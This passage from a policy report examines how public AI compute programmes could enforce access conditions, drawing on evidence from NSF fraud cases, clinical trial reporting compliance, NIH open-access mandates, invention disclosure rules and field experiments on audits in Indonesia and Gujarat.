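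The non-profit director in the table was already debarred for misconduct on an earlier NSF award when his organisation received NSF money again. The money came through a subaward, in which a grant holder passes part of its funding to another organisation, and he falsely certified that neither he nor the organisation was barred. In public compute, the equivalent would be a banned researcher working under a colleague's allocation. Operators therefore need to check everyone who requests an account, as well as lead researchers, against the list of banned people.

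Fraud in a grant programme can also spread to public compute, since the NAIRR pilot admits start-ups that hold federal grants. In 2014 prosecutors charged two Florida scientists with creating companies to obtain about $10 million in small-business awards from NSF and other agencies. According to the indictment, they had invented endorsements and backdated documents. Such a company would have seemed well qualified to a compute programme, and checking that its grants existed would have confirmed only that another agency had believed its applications.

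Penalties for plagiarism are milder and probably closer to what most breaches of access conditions deserve. In several cases reported in March 2014, NSF required the researchers to certify for one or two years that their proposals contained no plagiarism, and barred some of them from reviewing applications. A compute programme could require a group that filed a careless report to submit its next two reports early, and bar its members from review panels until then.

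### Cases that never come to light

The known cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of breach is. A breach becomes known only if somebody notices it and reports it to a body that can investigate, and that body publishes the result. Cryptocurrency mining is unusually likely to meet these conditions because it keeps processors busy for long periods on a machine the operator can watch, and non-experts can recognise it as improper. A breach is much easier to miss when a project never releases its model or leaves awkward sources out of its list of training data.

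Suppose 10 out of 1,000 allocations involve mining and 100 end with a broken promise to publish. If operators detect 60 per cent of the mining and 2 per cent of the broken promises, the public will hear of six miners and two groups that failed to publish. Mining would appear three times as common as broken promises, when it is actually a tenth as common. A funder that designed its rules around the known cases would spend too much on monitoring processors and too little on following up finished projects.

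Counting complaints can also overstate fraud. In 2018 the inspector general looked into allegations that a small business and a university had misused NSF funds, and could not substantiate them. In another case, a researcher was said to have charged more than 100 per cent of his working time to grants, and most of the allegations also failed.

Proactive reviews are better evidence than investigations that start from a complaint. The inspector general's office did a preliminary review of 150 small companies that had been through an NSF training programme for entrepreneurs, asked further questions about four of them and opened a full investigation into one. An earlier proactive review of scholarship awards led investigators to a Maryland community college that had paid ineligible students, and the college returned $47,970. The reviews found problems that might otherwise have stayed hidden,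 but neither was designed to estimate how many recipients break the rules.

An operator could estimate how often projects fail to release what they promised by checking a random sample of finished ones. If it checked 100 and found no breaches, it could be 95 per cent confident that the rate among all its finished projects was below 3 per cent. If inspectors would have missed half of all breaches, that limit rises to about 6 per cent. Checking whether a paper or a set of weights is online takes minutes, so an operator could do this every year. Checking whether the description of the training data is honest takes far longer, and the operator might manage only ten projects. If it found no breaches among those ten, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

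## Compliance studies and field experiments from other public funding

No operator of public compute seems to have published a sample of this kind, and nobody seems to have run an experiment on access conditions. The best evidence comes from similar duties elsewhere, especially in medical research, where American funders and regulators have asked people to publish their results for about 20 years.

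### Clinical trial results

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials (the companies or institutions responsible for them) to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year after they finish measuring the main outcome. A rule in force since 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and lets the FDA, which regulates medicines, fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day. The duty is much like a final report on a compute allocation, since it has a set format and a deadline, and anyone can see whether the sponsor has met it.

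DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due under the rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9 per cent of the 4,209 trials, and on time or late for 63.8 per cent. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4 per cent. The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no sign that it had fined anyone.

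Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjustment for other differences between the trials. The sponsors with the most registered trials had 17 times the smallest sponsors' odds of ever reporting, probably because large drug companies employ people to file these reports. The hypothetical start-up with its single allocation of 100,000 GPU-hours looks much more like the smallest sponsors.

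Reporting has since improved a little. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the website, compared with 36.2 per cent in the 2019 count. The FDA did not say what period its figure covers, and sponsors of older trials have had more time to catch up, so the true improvement may be smaller.

A posted result can also be wrong. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared entries on the website with papers on late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74 per cent of cases. Some discrepancies were no doubt trivial, but these were prominent trials with many readers, so a funder should expect at least as many errors in model documentation that hardly anyone reads.

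### Letters without fines

The FDA can also send a sponsor a preliminary notice, which costs far less than a fine. This letter warns that results seem to be missing and that the agency will check again in 30 days. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used a freedom of information request to obtain all 58 letters sent between 2013 and April 2021, of which 57 concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90 per cent of the 57 recipients had reported, and those who reported after getting the letter took a median of about three weeks.

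The FDA chose whom to write to and had no comparison group, so some recipients might have reported anyway. Still, chance is unlikely to explain so many quick replies from sponsors that had already missed a one-year deadline. The weakness was that the FDA sent too few letters. Even if all 57 had gone to sponsors of the 1,523 trials with missing results in September 2019, they would have covered less than 4 per cent of those trials.

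The FDA has since become more active. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). But TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* noted in April that the agency had not yet collected any fines. When campaigners petitioned it to impose fines, it refused but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

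People disagree about why sponsors fail to report. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. In some cases the sponsor no longer exists. The quick response to the letters supports Wicks and Clissold's view, because a company determined to hide a failed trial would probably not report before receiving a formal notice. If compute recipients are similar, a letter to a named person before the deadline would bring in many reports that would otherwise be missing, but it would do little when a start-up had closed or an owner wanted to sell its model.

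Letters from people without enforcement power seem to have less effect. The campaign group UAEM contacted sponsors with poor records. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that compliance among 39 of them rose by an average of 2.17 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026, though some got worse. Three months is a short time, but the result suggests that compute funders may not be able to rely on journalists and campaigners to enforce their conditions from a public register.

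### When the next payment depends on it

Unlike the FDA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has money that researchers are waiting for. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022) describes an audit of all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. Half were run by NIH's own scientists and half by universities and other outside institutions.

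| Results | NIH's own scientists | Outside institutions |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 20 | 15 |
| Late | 11 | 1 |
| Missing at the time of the audit | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 36 | 36 |

NIH began reminding its own scientists about six months before the deadline and sent notices to 15 of the 16 who missed it. It gave outside institutions no advance reminder, and its central office for outside grants sent a notice to only one of the 21 that failed to report on time. The two groups reported on time at only modestly different rates, but NIH's scientists eventually reported 86 per cent of their trials and the outside institutions only 44 per cent. Reminders are probably part of the reason. But NIH also employs its own scientists and can put pressure on them in ways it cannot with a university professor.

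Before a federal funder releases the rest of a grant, or a new grant to the same recipient, the law requires it to check that the recipient has posted any results that are due. NIH did not use this power to withhold funding from outside institutions. An official told the auditors that doing so would stop funding to an entire institution. Those responsible for 21 of the 37 trials with late or missing results started a new NIH-funded trial before submitting those results.

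A penalty that hits a whole university is too severe to use, because most of the people it hurts have done nothing wrong. A supercomputing centre that could only suspend all of a university's accounts would probably never do so. As written, the rules at Argonne and EuroHPC avoid this problem by barring lead researchers or research groups instead.

NIH then made the check automatic. Columbia University warned researchers in *Update and reminders for clinical trial registration and results reporting* that NIH's system would reject a yearly progress report if a linked trial had broken the rules. Researchers need that report to get their next year of funding, so NIH staff don't have to decide whether to penalise them. NIH later found that researchers had reported 96 per cent of the 530 trials due in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, but only 37 per cent on time, according to CenterWatch's *NIH Considers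 Increased Enforcement as Two-Thirds of Trials Miss Reporting Deadlines*.

The automatic check explains only part of the rise from 44 to 96 per cent. Researchers had more time to report before the later count, and 14 of the 25 results missing from the audit had arrived by February 2022. NIH also started contacting late researchers more actively, as Harvard Catalyst's *NIH toughens enforcement of delayed clinical trials reporting* explains. But NIH achieved the improvement with few resources. A separate federal audit, summarised by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, found that a single compliance officer monitored reporting on outside grants and that NIH had not yet suspended any funding.

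Few reports arrived on time, probably because researchers respond to the date when a missing report has consequences. If there are none until the next progress report, that becomes the real deadline. A compute operator that wants documentation by a certain date should therefore release the held-back hours on that date, not months later.

Compliance may also depend on whether the recipient still wants something from the funder. The Milken Institute found that after the 2017 rule, sponsors of all kinds reported more data on who took part in their trials, but reporting increased much faster in NIH-funded trials. NIH had introduced its own reporting condition at about the same time. The institute attributes the difference to the hope of further grants, which is plausible, but NIH-funded researchers may differ from others in ways the institute did not measure.

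The other comparison concerns companies seeking approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, found that sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials covered by the 2007 law and for 10 of the 101 that were not. These companies had a product to sell and needed to stay on good terms with the regulator. However, the study included only approved drugs, so it left out the failed products whose results a company would most want to hide.

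### Open access to papers

Public funders have also required researchers to make their papers free to read. NIH's policy developed in stages, so we can see roughly what each stage added.

| Stage | Share of papers deposited |
|---|---|
| Voluntary request, May to December 2005 | About 4 per cent |
| Soon after Congress made it compulsory in December 2007 | Nearly 60 per cent |
| Before NIH began delaying payments | 75 per cent |
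| April 2014, after payments had been delayed for some months | 82 per cent |

The first figure comes from Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006), which counted 1,636 deposits out of about 43,000 eligible papers. The second comes from Albanese's *Is the NIH Mandate Working?*, and the last two come from Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014). By far the largest increase came when depositing papers became mandatory. In American plans for public compute that only "encourage" open source, the encouragement will therefore probably have very little effect.

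Delaying payments also helped, but less. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, withheld 63 payments in a year, and its compliance rate rose from 55 to 69 per cent. Both funders closed a little under a third of the gap between their earlier rate and full compliance. Neither had a control group, and rates were probably rising anyway as researchers got used to the rules, so even these gains may overstate the effect.

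NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* warned that from spring 2013 at the earliest, NIH would delay yearly grant renewals until the recipient's papers complied with the policy. Researchers seem to have reacted before the delays began in July. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) reports that authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for deposit in May 2013, about twice the monthly average of 5,100 in 2011–12. Many of those manuscripts were presumably a backlog, so one month's surge is weak evidence about the permanent effect.

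The University of Maryland told its researchers that, according to NIH, missing papers had delayed about 20 per cent of yearly grant renewals. A minor paper by a former student could hold up the money for a laboratory's salaries. In public compute, the equivalent would be a training run that stops because a form is incomplete. It would help if the operator told users what was missing a month before their hours ran out.

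*Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018) compared 12 North American and European funders. Of the 1.3 million papers covered by the funders' rules, two-thirds were free to read, according to the summary in The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (2018). About nine in ten papers were free at NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which both withhold money when researchers don't comply, but only about a quarter were free at Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities. This is consistent with enforcement working, but medicine also has a well-established central archive and the humanities do not.

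All these figures concern a duty that takes very little effort, since the researcher has already written the paper, wants people to read it, and can deposit a copy in a few minutes. The closest equivalents in public compute are publishing a paper and a model card. Withholding payments moved NIH's rate by seven points, but a funder can infer almost nothing from that about whether a company would give away model weights worth $2 million.

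### Inventions made with public money

Invention disclosure is a better parallel for a commercially valuable model, because the recipient may prefer to keep it from the funder. Under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, American universities and companies can keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. In return, they must tell the funder about each invention, normally within two months after the inventor reports it to them, and mention the federal support in the patent. The government also gets a free licence to use the invention.

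Recipients of federal money complied poorly with invention disclosure rules for years. In *Reporting Requirements for Federally Sponsored Inventions Need Revision*, the US General Accounting Office (1999) compared government records with more than 2,000 patents issued in 1997 to federally funded organisations. It found that recipients were not following the disclosure rules, that the government's records of its licences were inaccurate and incomplete, and that some inventions were not recorded at all. As a result, agencies did not always know which inventions they had a right to use. The audit covered only patented inventions, so it missed any that companies kept as trade secrets. A model that a start-up keeps private on its own servers would be just as hard to find.

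Patents may not disclose the public funding behind an invention. In 2020 Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, reported that the patents it had examined from the vaccine maker Moderna did not mention federal support, although the company had received a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency. This does not prove a breach, because the company need only declare inventions that the funded work produced, and an outsider cannot easily tell which ones those are. It is easier to link a model to the public compute used to train it, provided the operator has logged the training run and recorded a hash of the resulting weights.

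Compute programmes should study the Bayh–Dole penalty that lets the government take ownership of an invention if the recipient fails to report it. The US Army used it against Campbell Plastics, a small company that had developed part of a gas mask under an Army contract and not reported the invention on the required form. An appeals court upheld the Army's decision in 2004. The penalty works even against a company with no money, and it grows with the invention's value. A compute agreement could similarly give the funder the right to publish any model that the recipient failed to declare. The funder would still have to obtain the model's weights, whereas a patent can be transferred on paper.

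### Audits of village roads

The strongest evidence on audits comes from experiments outside research funding. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before work began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely check the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 per cent.

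Olken measured the result independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with what each village said it had spent. Without the extra audits, a little over a quarter of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit cut the missing share by about 8 percentage points.

This is convincing evidence that audits can deter theft. Like a compute allocation, each road was a single project with an end date, so the effect did not depend on a yearly renewal. An operator could copy the method by telling every large recipient, when it signs the agreement, that an auditor will check its use of the machine.

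But more than two-thirds of the loss remained even when an audit was certain. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as poor paperwork, and seldom had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Village officials also responded by giving more project jobs to relatives, which the auditors were less likely to punish. A start-up that expects an audit of its logs might likewise stop reselling compute hours but describe its data less accurately.

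Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending themselves. In some villages, organisers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials explained their spending. Attendance rose and less of the wage money went missing, but total losses hardly changed because officials could still steal from the materials budget. Villagers knew what they had been paid but not how much gravel was in the road. Supercomputer users have a similar problem, since they can see the queue but not one another's training data.

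### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 factories.

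About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making up numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not from a few dishonest firms. The factories also cut their pollution, and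 the worst polluters cut it most.

Suppose a start-up's access agreement requires an outside safety test and lets the start-up choose the tester. A tester who fails the model may lose the customer, and other start-ups will hear about it. If self-hired testers were as unreliable as the Gujarat auditors, they would report only about 12 per cent of failures (7 divided by 59). With repayment of $274,000 as the penalty, the expected cost of a breach would be about $32,500, so the start-up would save money by ignoring a $40,000 duty even if every project were audited. Cutting the false passes by 80 per cent would raise the expected cost to about $226,000. The Gujarat auditors inspected factories, not language models, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of auditor can matter.

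Copying the new system would be fairly cheap. Suppose a programme makes 50 allocations like the start-up's, worth $13.7 million in total, and pays $10,000 for each audit. Repeating one audit in five would bring the total cost to $600,000, or 4.4 per cent of the value of the computing time. Recipients could pay this through a flat charge, as long as they could not choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. A start-up should be able to reject an auditor that also works for a competitor, but the operator would then pick the replacement at random.

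Repeat checks should work better on models than on chimneys. An honest auditor and an honest checker can get different readings from a chimney because smoke changes from day to day, whereas a model's weights stay the same, and a recorded hash shows that both testers have the same file. Published tests with fixed settings should therefore give nearly identical scores. Red-teaming is harder to repeat because the results depend heavily on the tester's skill.

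The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether random assignment, central payment or repeat checks mattered most. A funder that adopted only one of them might see a much smaller effect. The regulator could also close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, which gave the owners a strong reason to care about an honest report. A supercomputing centre has no such power over a start-up that has already taken its model elsewhere.

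*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a related experiment in Gujarat, in which Duflo and colleagues more than doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories. The inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters or impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator had already been using its judgement to visit the factories it suspected most. A compute operator should probably run a modest number of random audits to estimate how common breaches are, and aim the rest at projects with suspicious logs or overdue reports.

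### An ethics review before the money

Only one of these cases involved AI research. At Stanford University, researchers who applied for certain internal AI grants had to go through an Ethics and Society Review before they could receive the money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) helped design and run the review, and they describe its first year in *Ethics and society review*.

The researchers wrote a short statement on how their project might harm society or particular groups, and what they would do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the statement and either approved it or asked for changes. The panel considered 41 proposals that year. Of the 35 that sought smaller grants, it sent 10 back for further discussion, and eventually approved every project.

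In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of the researchers who replied said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to repeat it. They also wanted more help identifying risks. These are good results for a process that could easily have become a formality, and they partly ease the worry that academics would resent any such review.

But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how many projects would have changed anyway between the proposal and the start of work. The researchers were also answering questions from colleagues who might review their next application. Everyone who replied had passed the review, which makes it easier to think well of it. A survey of this kind also cannot show whether the researchers later did what they had promised.

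The model would suit the application stage of a compute programme quite well, since the panel acts before the recipient gets anything and mostly improves projects instead of blocking them. It might work less well for a start-up, because investors may have paid for the feature that worries the panel, while an academic can narrow a study or leave out a sensitive dataset without losing much.

### What carries over to a single allocation

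Automatic checks are the easiest of these methods to copy. NIH's system could block a progress report because every trial has a registration number that appears in both the grant record and on the public website. A compute operator could number each model in the same way, and its software could withhold more hours until the start-up had uploaded the model card and test results. NIH's researchers complained that the website required trial results in a different format from the original proposal. The operator should avoid this mistake, and could do so by pre-filling the final report with the start-up's application, so that the start-up only has to record what changed.

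Withholding payments can also be applied to compute, but NIH has a yearly opportunity to do so because a laboratory with a five-year grant needs its approval every year. The start-up would never ask for a renewal, so the operator has to create similar checkpoints by holding back part of the allocation or releasing it in stages.

The legal setting is harder to reproduce. No sponsor has paid the FDA a fine for missing results, but every letter mentions possible fines and prosecution. A letter from a supercomputing centre would be backed only by a contract, and perhaps not a very clear one. It might still work on a university group that had forgotten its obligations, but it would not be safe to assume that 90 per cent of start-ups would respond.

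The duties also differ, since a recipient loses far less by posting trial results or a paper than by giving away a valuable model. None of the studies here measured what happens when compliance would destroy most of a small company's value. Invention disclosure comes closest, and compliance with it was bad before 1999.

Funders could run their own experiments at little cost instead of continuing to rely on analogies. An operator could send half of its recipients a reminder a month before the final report is due, or hold back 10 per cent of the hours from some projects and 20 per cent from others. If 60 per cent of projects normally file on time and a reminder raised this to 80 per cent, the operator would need about 80 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and EuroHPC easily supports enough projects for that.
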